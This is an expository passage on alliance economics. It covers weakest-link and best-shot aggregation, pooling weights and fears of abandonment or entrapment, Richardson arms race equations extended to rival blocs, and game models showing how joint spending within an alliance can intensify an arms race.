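Joint products change what a country gets from its own spending, and the *aggregation rule*, the way separate contributions combine into the shared good, changes what it gets from its allies' spending. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) that his field had always assumed the total to be a simple *sum*, although many shared goods work differently. Under a *weakest-link* rule the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, and under a *best-shot* rule the largest one does.

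Allies' ground forces roughly add up, since another division is useful whoever supplies it. Military secrets follow the weakest-link rule because, as Arce and Sandler observe, one careless member can reveal them. They find a best-shot element in NATO's 1999 campaign in Kosovo, which depended heavily on American weapons that could work through cloud. The less advanced aircraft of ten other allies would not together have matched that capability.

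The rules create very different incentives. The table uses the two allies with incomes of 100 and 95, a security weight of 0.1 and no private benefits:

| Rule | Larger ally spends | Smaller ally spends | Level of defence | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7.63 | 2.63 | 10.26 | 19.5 |
| Weakest link | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.75 |
| Best shot | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 19.5 |

Under the weakest-link rule, an ally gains nothing by spending more than the other and loses protection by spending less. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to his article describes the resulting reaction function, in which a country matches its partner's spending up to the most it would ever want to spend. The smaller ally's limit is 9.5, so both spend 9.5. That is within 3% of the best level because neither can substitute the other's spending for its own.

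The smaller ally also has the heavier burden, spending 10% of its income while the larger ally spends 9.5%. The gap widens with the difference in size. If the smaller ally's income were 50, both countries would spend 5, which is 10% of the smaller ally's income but 5% of the larger ally's. Whether Olson and Zeckhauser's exploitation hypothesis holds therefore depends on the aggregation rule as well as on who benefits.

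However, the good result under this rule depends on each ally trusting the other to do its part. If each expects the other to spend 3, both will spend 3, which is also a Nash equilibrium. Hirshleifer expected the allies to reach the highest level they could both accept, which is plausible if they talk to each other. He also thought the rule explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their part. The rule may also help explain Britain's effort after 1941, alongside Olson and Zeckhauser's idea of a superior good.

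When one member is too poor to reach an adequate standard, richer allies may want to help, but giving cash works badly. An ally with a security weight of 0.1, for example, would spend only a tenth of any gift on defence. Arce and Sandler suggest that a donor with an advantage in producing the good should often supply it directly, for example by sending its own specialists to secure an ally's network. They also warn that recipients may do less once they expect such help. The same problem arises with export controls on chips, where one member that lets chips through can undo much of the others' work.

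Best shot gives the strongest incentive to free ride. Once one ally has provided 10, a contribution of 5 from the other would be wasted, so the other contributes nothing. The model does not determine which ally contributes, because there is another equilibrium in which the smaller ally provides 9.5 and the larger nothing. The two might also each wait for the other to begin. Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall is worse under best shot than under a sum, though with only two allies the difference is slight.

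Laboratory subjects behaved much as he predicted. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), Glenn Harrison and Hirshleifer had subjects contribute one after another under each rule. Free riding was least common under weakest link and most common under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer suggested that this might help explain why people generally free ride less than the standard theory predicts, since not every shared good in ordinary life is a simple sum of contributions.

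### Which rule fits a real alliance?

Richardson assumed the sum rule when he added the French and Russian budgets to test his equations. Other assumptions are just as reasonable for the same countries. Germany planned for a war on two fronts. If it could defeat one opponent quickly and then turn on the other, the opposing alliance was only as strong as the army that was defeated first. But if one army able to invade Germany would have been enough to decide the war, the alliance's strongest army mattered most.

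In *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances* (1994), Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler extended the joint-product model to cover both possibilities and devised a statistical procedure for choosing between them. They applied it to the Triple Entente (France, Russia and Britain) and the Triple Alliance (Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy) from 1880 to 1914, and to NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The procedure matters because the same budgets can provide different amounts of security. Budgets of 10 and 2 provide 12 units of security if they are added together, 10 under best shot and 2 under weakest link.

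*The Triple Entente and the Triple Alliance 1880–1914* (Conybeare and Sandler, 1990), an earlier analysis, found that members generally treated their allies' military effort as a complement to their own rather than a substitute. There was some free riding, which Harrison places in France and Russia. A weakest-link rule would produce complementarity, because each ally matches the others, but private benefits and mutual suspicion could produce it too, and there was plenty of both. Germany could do little for Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary most needed help. Italy and Austria-Hungary armed against each other while they were allies and went to war in 1915.

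In *The role of aggregation technologies in the provision of supranational public goods*, Dutheil de la Rochère, Josselin and Rocaboy (2011) concluded that best shot describes NATO from 1955 to 1970 and the sum describes it afterward. This fits the history of NATO's doctrine well, since the alliance relied nearly entirely on its largest nuclear force in the first period and more on conventional armies in the second. *NATO's Approach* reports that the same economists later found no return to best shot with President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in the 1980s, though the plan might have caused one.

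*NATO's Approach* itself argues that no single rule fits modern war. It treats land, sea and air forces as sums, cyber defence as weakest link and satellites as best shot. These domains then support each other. During Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, for example, cyberattacks disrupted Georgian command networks as Russian troops and aircraft attacked. The article represents all these relationships with one formula:

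Q = α[(q₁^ν + q₂^ν + … + qₙ^ν)/n]^(1/ν)

When ν is 1, defence is proportional to the sum. A very large negative ν gives the weakest-link case, and a very large positive ν gives the best-shot case. For any ν below 1, strengthening one domain makes it more productive to strengthen another. For example, if ν is close to 0 and α is 1, 9 units of land forces and 1 of satellites provide a defence of 3, and a second unit of satellites adds 1.24. If an ally has already raised the land forces to 16, that second unit of satellites adds 1.66.

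*NATO's Approach* concludes that when large allies build up in one domain, smaller ones will build up in others, making burden-sharing fairer. This does not quite follow, because additional security is worth less to a country that already has more of it. With logarithmic preferences, this effect exactly cancels the smaller ally's incentive to build up in this example, so it spends the same on satellites as before. That is still much better than in the pure public-good model, where it would cut its budget by nine-tenths of whatever its ally added.

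### How much of an ally's army counts

Under a *weighted sum*, contributions add up, but some count for more than others. Arce and Sandler use this rule for threats such as terrorism and revolution, whose effect on a country depends on how far away they are and in which direction they spread. The rule fits most armies better than a plain sum does, because an ally's tank brigade helps more when it is a day's drive from the threatened border than when it is across an ocean. Each country also gets a larger share of the benefit from its own spending, so the shortfall is usually smaller than under a plain sum.

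The simplest version gives all allied arms the same weight. The *pooling weight*, s, is the fraction of an ally's arms that a country counts as its own, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The country's security then depends on q + sQ₋ᵢ, and its reaction function becomes

q = wI − (1 − w)sQ₋ᵢ

With w = 0.1, each unit of allied spending reduces the country's own by 0.9 if s is 1 and by 0.45 if s is 0.5. For the allies with incomes of 100 and 95, the equilibrium changes as follows:

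| s | Larger ally spends | Smaller ally spends | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 9.50 | 19.50 |
| 0.5 | 7.18 | 6.27 | 13.45 |
| 0.9 | 6.70 | 4.07 | 10.77 |
| 1 | 7.63 | 2.63 | 10.26 |

Total spending rises as the allies rely on each other less, but this does not make them better off. With no pooling, each consumes less and is less secure than with full pooling. The larger ally does slightly better at 0.5 than at 1, because its partner free rides less. Niou and Zeigler likewise found that some friction can benefit allies.

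The value of s depends partly on physical factors, such as distance, rail capacity and whether one country's guns can fire another's ammunition. The rest is a judgement about whether the ally will fight. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) described two fears that shape this judgement. *Abandonment* is the fear that an ally will not honour its obligation. *Entrapment* is the fear of having to fight for an ally's interests that one shares only partly or not at all. Measures that reduce one fear tend to increase the other. For example, a firm promise reassures the ally but may also encourage it to take risks that could draw the promiser into a war.

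Even a small chance of abandonment has a large effect on spending. Consider again the country with an income of 50 and an ally that spends 10, and give it a security weight of 0.12. If it is certain of the ally, it spends nothing. Suppose instead that it sees a one-in-six chance that the ally will not come to its aid. If it simply discounted the ally's arms by setting s at 5/6, it would still spend nothing.

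But a cautious government considers separately the war in which it has help and the war in which it fights alone. It puts five-sixths of its security weight, or 0.10, on the first and one-sixth, or 0.02, on the second. These are the same weights as in the earlier joint-product example, so it spends 2. Its doubt that help will come affects its budget as much as a pooling weight of 0.45 would. Only a country's own army can defend it when no ally comes, and this may account for much of the "private" benefit that countries seem to get from their own forces.

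Fear of entrapment lowers s less directly. A government that worries about a reckless ally can try to restrain it by hinting that help may not come. Snyder noted that a vague commitment gives a country more influence over its ally, while a firm one gives it more influence over the enemy. Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary, faced this problem in July 1914. A clear promise of support might have emboldened France and Russia, and a clear refusal might have emboldened Germany. His eventual warning that Britain could not remain neutral came too late to affect German decisions. Historians disagree about whether an earlier warning would have prevented the war.

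Snyder argued that these fears are worse in a *multipolar* system, with several great powers who can change sides, than in a *bipolar* one with two. Before 1914, each ally had to worry that the other might leave. During the Cold War, Western Europe had no alternative ally, and the United States could not let the Soviet Union take it. Snyder thought this security was a major reason NATO's members quarrelled so persistently, since their quarrels were unlikely to break up the alliance. The same security may therefore explain both a high pooling weight and bitter disputes about money.

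Snyder also distinguished two ways of depending on an ally. Western Europe needed American forces for its own defence, which he called direct dependence. The United States did not need European forces to defend itself, but it had a strategic interest in keeping Europe out of Soviet hands. Each member of an alliance may therefore have its own s. Luxembourg could count nearly all of America's arms towards its own defence, while America could count only a small share of Luxembourg's, regardless of the difference in their size.

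Scholars dispute how often entrapment happens. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which the United States fought a war for an ally that its own commitment had emboldened. One explanation is that Washington attaches conditions to its promises when it distrusts a partner. *How to entrap your protector* defends the older view that allies do entrap their protectors, citing the Ottoman Empire drawing Britain into the crisis before the Crimean War. The debate revived in June 2025, when American forces joined a conflict that Israel had begun by striking Iran's nuclear facilities. According to The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* (2025), some academics concluded that Israel had dragged the United States in. RAND's definition is narrower than theirs because it requires the ally to have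 behaved aggressively *because* of the American commitment, which is very hard to establish.

The pooling weight depends more on how much countries fear abandonment or entrapment than on how often either happens. Rubin (2026) argues that a country may be justified in breaking its promise of defence if it reasonably believes that its ally is about to entrap it and cannot otherwise reduce the danger. An ally that knows this has to plan for the promise being broken. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) describe how weaker allies try to manage both dangers at once. In a crisis they coordinate with their protector, look for international help and offer the adversary reasons to negotiate. These efforts can look like a loss of commitment, but Peh and colleagues see them as a way of preserving the alliance.

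A country can lose confidence in an ally much faster than it can build an army. If the country with an income of 50 relied completely on an ally that spends 10, it would have no forces of its own. If a single election or broken promise then reduced s to 0.25, it would want to spend 2.75, and with s at 0 it would want to spend 5. It would have to build an army from nothing, and its enemies would probably have noticed the change too.

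## Allied arms in Richardson's arms race equations

In the examples so far, a country that lost confidence in its ally bought more arms of its own, and no further buildup followed. In an arms race, the rival would then buy more as well, giving both allies a reason to buy still more. Richardson's equations can model this feedback once they include a way to represent an alliance.

### Richardson's rule

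With three or more nations, each has a separate defence coefficient for every other. *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race* (Šiljak, 1976) quotes Richardson's rule that when some of them form an alliance, the coefficients between the allies "sink to zero", meaning that the allies stop fearing each other's arms.

Suppose three countries all have a fatigue coefficient of a = 1, a defence coefficient of k = 0.6 towards each of the others, and a grievance of g = 10, in billions of dollars a year. Any two of them alone would level off at $25 billion of arms each, because k is below a. But when all three fear one another, each reacts to two rivals. Their combined defence coefficient of 1.2 exceeds the fatigue coefficient, so arms grow without limit. MacKay (2018), in *When Lanchester met Richardson*, quotes Richardson's remark that a triplet of nations may be unstable even if each of its three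 pairs is stable.

If two of the three now form an alliance under Richardson's rule, the race settles at $57 billion of arms for each ally and $79 billion for the outsider.

Šiljak proved that a Richardson race that would settle without an alliance still settles with one. A race settles only if, after giving each country a suitable weight, each country's fatigue coefficient is larger than the sum of the reactions its arms provoke in the others. An alliance makes some of those reactions smaller and none larger, so the condition still holds. No country's final level of arms rises, and the levels usually fall. This is true even if the coefficients between allies stay above zero, and the same argument covers countries that become neutral.

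Šiljak acknowledged that outsiders might react more strongly to countries that have just formed an alliance, which the theorem does not allow for. In the example, the outsider's coefficient can rise from 0.6 to about 0.83 before arms again grow without limit. An alliance that looks like a preparation for war could raise it that much.

Under Richardson's rule, allies no longer fear each other's arms, but the rule also leaves out the protection those arms provide. France would build the same forces against Germany whether its Russian ally had a million soldiers or none, as long as Germany's forces stayed the same.

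### Counting an ally's arms

Morrow describes arms and alliances as two ways for a country to become more secure, each with its own political drawback. Arms take resources from the civilian economy, while an alliance requires a country to give up interests that conflict with its ally's. If an alliance can replace arms, an ally's arms should enter a country's equation with a minus sign.

The pooling weight, s, provides one. Suppose two rival blocs have n members each, and all the countries have the same coefficients. Let Y be the rival bloc's total arms, and X₋ᵢ the total held by country i's allies. Country i's arms then change at the rate

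dxᵢ/dt = k(Y − sX₋ᵢ) − axᵢ + g

Each member of the rival bloc has the same equation with the two blocs exchanged. This extension of Richardson's model is derived here for illustration. When s is 0, the equation reduces to his rule for alliances, and when s is 1, each country reacts to the rival bloc's arms minus all of its own allies' arms.

Adding up the equations for all n members gives the change in the bloc's total, X. Each member's arms appear in the X₋ᵢ of n − 1 allies, so

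dX/dt = nkY − [a + (n − 1)ks]X + ng

This has the same form as Richardson's equation for a single country. The bloc reacts to its rival with a coefficient of nk, and its own arms hold it back with a coefficient of a + (n − 1)ks. Part of that restraint is fatigue, and the rest comes from allies who buy less because they feel protected. As in a race between two similar countries, arms level off only if the restraint is stronger than the reaction:

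nk < a + (n − 1)ks

Each member then ends up with g/[a + (n − 1)ks − nk].

With no pooling, the condition is nk < a, which becomes harder to meet as the blocs grow. With full pooling, it is k < a, whatever their size. If every country adds one unit of arms at the same time, each faces n more hostile units, but under full pooling its allies' n − 1 new units offset all but one of them. Each country therefore reacts to one additional unit, as it would in a race between two countries.

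The table shows two blocs of two countries, with the same coefficients as before (a = 1, k = 0.6, g = 10). All four countries start with no arms, and the figures are per country, in billions of dollars.

| Pooling weight (s) | After 10 years | After 20 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 86 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 82 | 138 | 250 |
| 1/3 | 100 | 200 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 153 | 494 | no limit |
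| 0 | 319 | 2,680 | no limit |

With full pooling, each country levels off at 2.5g, or $25 billion. Richardson's rule, in the last row, does not stop the race here, because each country now faces two rivals instead of one. The race settles if the weight s is above 1/3, and growth accelerates if it is below. At 1/3, each country adds $10 billion a year forever. It would be hard to tell from the budgets whether a race would settle, since the figures for s = 0.4 and s = 1/3 are still fairly close after ten years.

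The economists Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2016) published a similar idea in *A critique of the Richardson equations*. They noted that Richardson had required all the defence coefficients to be positive, and they allowed negative ones between allies to represent free riding. Their example has two allies and one rival, with fatigue coefficients of 0.05 and defence coefficients of magnitude 0.1. In the notation above, the allies have a pooling weight of 1.

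Because k is twice a, no alliance can stop this race, though alliances do slow it. If all three countries feared each other, arms would eventually grow at a rate of 0.15 a year. Richardson's rule reduces this to about 0.09, and full pooling to 0.05. Beckmann and colleagues describe the pooled case as an unstable "vortex", in which arms levels would spiral outwards. This seems to be a mistake, because with the coefficients they state, the equations have three real growth rates (0.05, 0.05 and −0.25), so arms grow without oscillating.

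### Doubt about allies

The table also shows that a loss of confidence in allies can restart an arms race. Suppose the four countries fully trust their allies and have settled at $25 billion each. Then the pooling weight in both blocs falls to 0.2, perhaps because a crisis has made several promises of help look doubtful. Each country starts to add arms, at first by $12 billion a year, and after ten years each has $209 billion. This happens without any increase in grievance or in fear of the rival bloc's weapons, because the countries have stopped counting most of their allies' arms.

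Larger alliances may need more trust. The race settles only if s is greater than (nk − a)/[(n − 1)k]. With the same coefficients, the threshold is 0.33 for blocs of two, 0.67 for blocs of three, 0.83 for blocs of five and 0.93 for blocs of ten. In blocs of ten, the race would not settle if every country discounted its allies' arms by just a tenth, because s would be 0.9.

But this assumes that each new member reacts to the rival as strongly as the old ones do, and a small country probably could not. If a bloc's combined reaction stays at 1.2 however many members share it, the threshold falls from 1/3 with two members towards 1/6 as the bloc grows. Enlargement therefore makes the race harder to settle only to the extent that new members add to the blocs' total reaction.

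One bloc may lose confidence while the other does not. If the members of one bloc still pool fully and those of the other do not pool at all, the first bloc's restraint is 1.6 and the second's is 1. The product of the restraints (1.6 × 1 = 1.6) still exceeds the product of the reactions (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), so in this example pooling by one bloc is enough to settle the race.

The race settles at a much higher level, though. Each member of the doubting bloc ends up with $175 billion and each member of the confident bloc with $137.5 billion, compared with $25 billion when both blocs pooled. It also settles slowly, with the remaining distance halving about every eleven years. The confident allies behave as before, but their arms more than quintuple because their rivals distrust each other. A bloc that tries to split the opposing alliance may therefore provoke more rearmament than it prevents.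 If the confident bloc also develops doubts and its pooling weight falls below 0.73, the race no longer settles.

Pooling might also make a bloc look more dangerous, if integrated allied forces frighten the rival more than separate ones, as in Šiljak's caveat about outsiders. These equations leave this out, because the rival simply adds up the bloc's arms, whether or not the members can use them together. If both blocs pool fully and continue to offset allied arms at a rate of 0.6, the race settles only while each country's reaction to rival arms is below 0.8. Pooling would therefore undo its own calming effect if it raised this reaction by more than a third, from 0.6 to above 0.8.

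### Unequal burdens within a bloc

The same restraint that slows the race between blocs lets allies drift apart. Subtracting one ally's equation from another's gives

d(xᵢ − xⱼ)/dt = −(a − ks)(xᵢ − xⱼ)

when both have the same grievance. With no pooling, a gap between two allies closes at the rate a, because the better-armed country feels more fatigue. Pooling works against this. The less-armed ally feels protected and holds back, while its partner sees little help coming and keeps buying. In the worked example, a gap halves in about eight months when s is 0 and in about 21 months when s is 1.

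Permanent differences between allies also have a larger effect under full pooling. Suppose the two members of one bloc have grievances of 15 and 5, which leaves their average unchanged at 10. With a pooling weight of 0.5, they settle at $107 billion and $93 billion, so one has 15% more arms than the other. With full pooling, they settle at $37.5 billion and $12.5 billion, and one has three times as many arms as the other. As in Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, the ally with the stronger reasons to arm carries a disproportionate share.

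If ks is greater than a, each ally wants to cut its arms by more than one unit for every unit the other adds, so any gap between them widens until one disarms and the other carries the whole burden. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, allies always cut by less than one unit, because they spend a little of what they gain on more defence.

This can happen even when the race between the blocs is not out of control, provided the rival reacts weakly. For example, two allies with k = 1.2, a = 1 and s = 1 might face a single rival whose defence coefficient is only 0.1, with all three having a grievance of 10. The allies could in principle hold $11.2 billion each for ever, but if one has slightly more, the gap doubles about every three and a half years. That ally ends up with $25 billion, its partner with nothing and the rival with $12.5 billion. Which ally pays depends on which happened to start ahead,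 even if the two are the same size.

Without pooling, these allies would have stayed equal, at about $29 billion each. Pooling reduced the total but made an even division of the burden unstable. This does not contradict Šiljak's theorem, which covers only coefficients that are zero or positive.

The outcome is less lopsided between two identical blocs. Since s cannot exceed 1, ks can exceed a only if k does too, and then both blocs' arms grow without limit anyway. Unless pooling is complete, each bloc's total grows faster than the gap between its members, so their shares become more equal even as the gap widens.

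### When allies match each other

A negative s represents complementary arms, like those of the border state that buys more when its allies offer more reinforcements. Each ally's purchases then lead the other to buy more, in addition to what it buys in response to the rival bloc.

For instance, if k is 0.45 and a is 1, two blocs of two countries with no pooling settle at $100 billion each. If s is −0.5, so that allied arms have half the effect of hostile ones, the same race has no limit. With that degree of matching, the race is stable only if k is below 0.4, compared with 0.5 under Richardson's rule and 1 with full pooling.

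Matching amplifies reductions too. If k is 0.3, a fall of $1 billion a year in every country's grievance lowers each country's final arms by $2.5 billion under Richardson's rule and by $4 billion when s is −0.5. Matching also keeps burdens more equal, because an ally that falls behind has a stronger reason to catch up.

At s = −1, each country reacts to its ally's arms exactly as it does to a rival's, so the equations are the same as if there were no alliance. This holds whether a government is matching a trusted partner or preparing to fight it.

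Conybeare and Sandler found matching in the alliances before 1914, which complicates Richardson's test on the years 1909–13. For two blocs of two countries, his slope of about 0.73 a year should equal nk − a − (n − 1)ks, but he could not estimate k, a and s separately. If a was 1, the slope is equally consistent with k = 0.87 and no pooling, k = 1.73 and full pooling, or k = 0.69 and allies who matched half of each other's arms. The data may show an arms race, but we cannot tell from them whether France and Russia were restraining each other's spending or adding to it.

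### Limits of the equations

All these results assume that countries react linearly. A country responds to the hundredth allied division as much as to the first, and if its allies are strong enough, the equations give it negative arms unless they include a floor at zero, as in the example of the ally that disarmed. In practice, pooling probably weakens as allied arms grow, because a government will want to keep some forces however many its allies have.

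The coefficients are hard to interpret, let alone measure. Smith points out that a could represent fatigue, as Richardson intended, but it could also represent bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a government moves towards the level of arms it wants. If a measures fatigue, a more war-weary public makes the race easier to stabilise. If it measures speed of adjustment, k rises in proportion to it, so a faster government changes only how soon the race reaches its outcome. Trust is unlikely to stay fixed, because a rival's build-up could draw allies closer together and raise s, or frighten some of them into leaving.

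Pooling shortens the delay at which an arms race becomes unstable, because it adds another reaction that can arrive too late. If every reaction has the same delay, extending Faria and Martynyuk's limit to the pooled equations gives a maximum delay of π/(2[a + (n − 1)ks + nk]). For the example with full pooling, this is just under seven months, compared with almost a year for two single countries with the same coefficients. Many governments set their defence budgets only once a year, so their reactions could take longer than the pooled limit allows.

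Beckmann and colleagues are more pessimistic about the whole family of models. They tested a later version that deals with hostility, not arms, using daily records of hostile and friendly acts between Ethiopia and Eritrea, which fought a war from 1998 to 2000. The model implies that a country's accumulated hostility should help predict its next moves, but they found that it did not. They accept that their criticism need not apply to arms races.

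They also simulated a more elaborate model in which each of three countries can feel differently towards the other two and reacts to changes in their hostility. In the simulation they report, only 13% of the runs settled. They drew the coefficients at random, including negative ones, so the figure shows how easily such systems become unstable but doesn't estimate how often real alliances do.

The equations also leave out budgets and foresight. A country whose economy produces only a few hundred billion dollars a year could not buy the $2,680 billion of arms in the last row of the table. Smith notes that economists usually account for this by adding national income to the equations. Foresight is harder to add, because a government that expects its rival to respond to every purchase may decide not to make the first one. Ihori (2018), in *Defense Expenditures and Allied Cooperation*, models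 two rival blocs of equal size as a game in which the countries choose what to spend and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

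## When cooperation inside an alliance speeds up the arms race

Olson and Zeckhauser's argument for ending free riding takes the enemy's spending as fixed. If the enemy answers an allied build-up with one of its own, the allies may pay more without becoming much safer. The economist Neil Bruce added this reaction to their theory in *Defence Expenditures by Countries in Allied and Adversarial Relationships* (1989) and concluded that an agreement to raise an alliance's defence spending can leave its members worse off than free riding did.

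Bruce thinks that even an agreement that benefits the alliance may be part of a *prisoner's dilemma* for the world, in which each side does better if it stops free riding, whatever the other side does, but both are worse off if both stop than if neither did. Ihori quotes two other economists, Todd Sandler and Keith Hartley, who thought that adversaries' reactions called for reconsidering "the whole notion of suboptimality of defense provision".

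Bruce's 1990 paper modeled two allies facing a single adversary. Ihori's 2018 model has two blocs with several members each, so members on both sides can free ride. It separates two effects of an agreement within a bloc to set spending together. The *cooperation effect* is what the members gain when they stop free riding on one another, and the *arms race effect* is what they lose when the rival bloc spends more in response.

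### Two blocs that choose their spending

Each bloc has n members, and every country has an income of I. If a bloc's total arms are X and its rival's are Y, its net security is A + X − Y. The constant A is its starting security, the amount it has whenever the two blocs are equally armed. Anything one bloc gains the other loses, so their net security always adds up to 2A. A country's satisfaction is

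U = c^(1−w) (A + X − Y)^w

where c is again consumption and w the security weight. Apart from the new measure of security, this is the earlier formula without its logarithms, which makes no difference to what a country chooses. It also makes the numbers easier to read, because a 10% fall in U is as bad as losing 10% of both consumption and net security.

When members set their budgets separately, each takes as given its starting security, its allies' arms and the rival's arms. Its reaction function has the same form as before:

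q = wI − (1−w)(A + X₋ᵢ − Y)

A unit of rival arms works like a loss of income. The country accepts a fraction w of the loss as lower security and makes up the rest by giving up consumption to buy arms. If all members of a bloc are alike and each member of the rival bloc spends r, this becomes

q = [wI − (1−w)A + n(1−w)r] / [n(1−w) + w]

The slope, n(1−w)/(n(1−w) + w), is how much each member adds when every member of the rival bloc adds 1.

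The pooled Richardson equations also settle at this slope when a = 1, s = 1 and k = 1 − w. Countries that weigh security against consumption can therefore reach the same equilibrium as Richardson's unthinking ones. The grievance term corresponds to wI − (1−w)A, so a country has a larger grievance if it is richer or starts out less secure. Since k is below a, the race settles.

If the members of a bloc agree on their spending, they count the benefit of each unit to all of them, and the reaction function is

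q = wI − (1−w)A/n + (1−w)r

The slope falls to 1 − w because each member now takes into account that its allies will also respond to the rival. The bloc therefore reacts less to each additional unit of rival arms, but its spending starts from a higher level. Suppose each bloc has three members with incomes of 10, starting security is 6 and w is 0.5. The reaction function is then q = 1 + 0.75r with separate budgets and q = 4 + 0.5r with an agreement. The agreement leads to higher spending for any r below 12, and no country in the example can afford 12 on an income of 10.

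When the members of each bloc set their budgets separately, they buy arms until their net security equals their consumption. Equally armed blocs have a net security of 6, so each country consumes 6 and spends 4 on arms. Under an agreement within a bloc, members buy arms until net security is three times their consumption, because each unit of arms protects three countries. If both blocs make such agreements, each country consumes 2 and spends 8 on arms. Cooperation in both blocs therefore doubles arms spending without making any country more secure.

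Each bloc has followed Olson and Zeckhauser's rule for an efficient alliance, but, as Ihori notes, the result is inefficient for the two blocs together because neither counts the harm its arms do to the other.

Arms spending can also absorb all the gains from economic growth. If every country's income rises from 10 to 12, each spends the additional 2 on arms, and its consumption and security stay the same. Transfers between contributors in the same bloc have no effect, as in Warr's theorem, but a transfer from one bloc to the other hurts the giver and helps the receiver. In *Public Goods and Public Bads*, Buchholz, Cornes and Rübbelke (2017) derived similar results on growth and redistribution from a general model in which a public good for one group is a public bad for another.

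### When an agreement pays

A bloc considering an agreement has to compare four outcomes. The table gives the satisfaction (U) of one member, with three members in each bloc as before:

| Which bloc sets its spending jointly | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.00 | 4.82 |
| Only the member's own bloc | 4.85 | 4.98 |
| Only the rival bloc | 3.60 | 4.08 |
| Both | 3.46 | 4.32 |

At w = 0.5, a bloc that cooperates alone makes itself worse off. If its rival kept spending 4 per country, the bloc would raise its own spending to 6 and its members' satisfaction would rise from 6 to 6.93. This gain of 0.93 is the cooperation effect. But the rival would be left with no security, so it raises its spending too. Spending settles at 7.2 per member in the cooperating bloc and 6.4 in its rival. The arms race effect lowers the cooperating members' satisfaction by 2.08, to 4.85, which is as bad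 as losing 19% of both their original consumption and their original net security.

At this weight, a bloc does better by letting its members free ride (3.60) than by having them cooperate (3.46), even if the rival bloc's members already cooperate. Both blocs therefore prefer to let their members free ride, which keeps the arms race at its lower level.

At w = 0.9, members of an alliance gain slightly if only their alliance cooperates, from 4.82 to 4.98, because the cooperation effect (0.36) is larger than the arms race effect (0.20). The rival drops to 4.08 but can recover part of the loss by cooperating as well. Both blocs then finish at 4.32, which is worse than if neither had cooperated and is the prisoner's dilemma that Bruce described.

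Between these cases, at weights from about 0.57 to about 0.79, a bloc wants to cooperate only if its rival does. At w = 0.7, for example, members have 4.65 when neither bloc cooperates and 3.35 when both do, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria. An alliance that set its budgets jointly by mistake, or for an unrelated political reason, could push its rival to do the same, and then neither would want to go back alone.

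Military spending is very high in these calculations. At w = 0.9, each country spends 93% of its income on arms even when it free rides. The spending levels depend on the choice of starting security, but the ranking of the four outcomes depends only on w and n. With a starting security of 80 instead of 6, free-riding members would spend 11% of their income and face the same dilemma.

The formula also reproduces Bruce's case of two allies and one adversary. With w = 0.5 and the same income and starting security, the allies spend 3 each if they decide separately, and the adversary spends 5. An agreement between the allies raises their spending to 5.33 each and the adversary's to 7.33. The allies become more secure, but they give up so much consumption that their satisfaction falls from 7.00 to 6.60. The adversary's satisfaction falls from 5.00 to 2.67.

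### Free riding as restraint

"Closer" alliances can mean more arms or fewer, depending on what the members do together. They may count on one another's forces without agreeing on budgets, or they may do both. The table compares these arrangements with an alliance whose members do not count on one another at all, using w = 0.5 and assuming both blocs do the same thing:

| Arrangement in both blocs | Reaction function | Spending per country |
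|---|---|---|
| No pooling | q = 2 + 1.5r | Rises until incomes run out |
| Pooling, separate budgets | q = 1 + 0.75r | 4 |
| Pooling, agreed budgets | q = 4 + 0.5r | 8 |

Without pooling, countries that all start with budgets of zero raise them to 2, then 5, then 9.5, and the next step would cost more than their whole income. Pooling stops this escalation, as it does in the Richardson equations. Agreed budgets restore some of the spending that pooling removed, but budgets still level off.

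A government can therefore be right to believe both that trust among allies calms an arms race and that a joint spending target will speed it up. Blocs that moved directly from no pooling to agreed budgets would spend less than before, but twice as much as if they had pooled their arms and let each member choose its own budget. The inefficiency that Olson and Zeckhauser found within a single alliance restrains the arms race between two alliances.

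Garfinkel (2004), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, reached a similar conclusion from a model of open conflict, in which groups compete for a resource and the winner takes all of it. Allies pool their efforts and, if they win, use the resource together. Since each ally leaves some of the effort to the others, alliances tend to make the conflict less severe. Garfinkel did not assume that alliances fight more effectively than single countries, or that allies remain at peace with each other.

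However, free riding is a poor substitute for an agreement between the blocs. If both disarmed completely, every country in the example would consume 10 and keep its net security of 6, raising its satisfaction from 6 to 7.75. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because any one country could raise its satisfaction to 8 by secretly buying 2 units of arms.

Ansink and Weikard (2025), in *Agreeing on public goods or bads*, studied agreements of this kind between parties that want different amounts of the same shared good. Their main example is the return of wolves to countries such as Germany, which conservationists welcome and sheep farmers resist. In their simplest case, one party works to raise the level of the good and another works to lower it by the same amount, so the level does not change. Both could save the effort by agreeing to stop.

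Ansink and Weikard found that an agreement including everyone is usually stable. It fails when the parties want nearly the same thing, since each then has a reason to leave the work to the others. That is encouraging for rivals, who by definition want different things, but they assumed binding agreements and payments that keep every party in the agreement, which hostile military blocs usually lack.

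### Blocs with unequal stakes

So far both blocs have cared equally about security. Ihori's main result in 2018 concerns a *vital* bloc, which gives security a high weight, and a *latent* bloc, which gives it a lower one. Ihori found that the latent bloc can organise itself while the vital bloc free rides, the opposite of what one would expect.

Suppose the latent bloc has a weight of 0.5 and the vital bloc 0.9, with everything else as before:

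| Which bloc cooperates | Latent bloc member | Vital bloc member |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.31 | 7.78 |
| Latent only | 2.47 | 6.19 |
| Vital only | 1.78 | 7.35 |
| Both | 2.01 | 6.13 |

Whatever the other bloc does, the latent bloc does better by cooperating and the vital bloc does better by not cooperating. The only equilibrium is therefore for the latent bloc to cooperate and the vital bloc not to.

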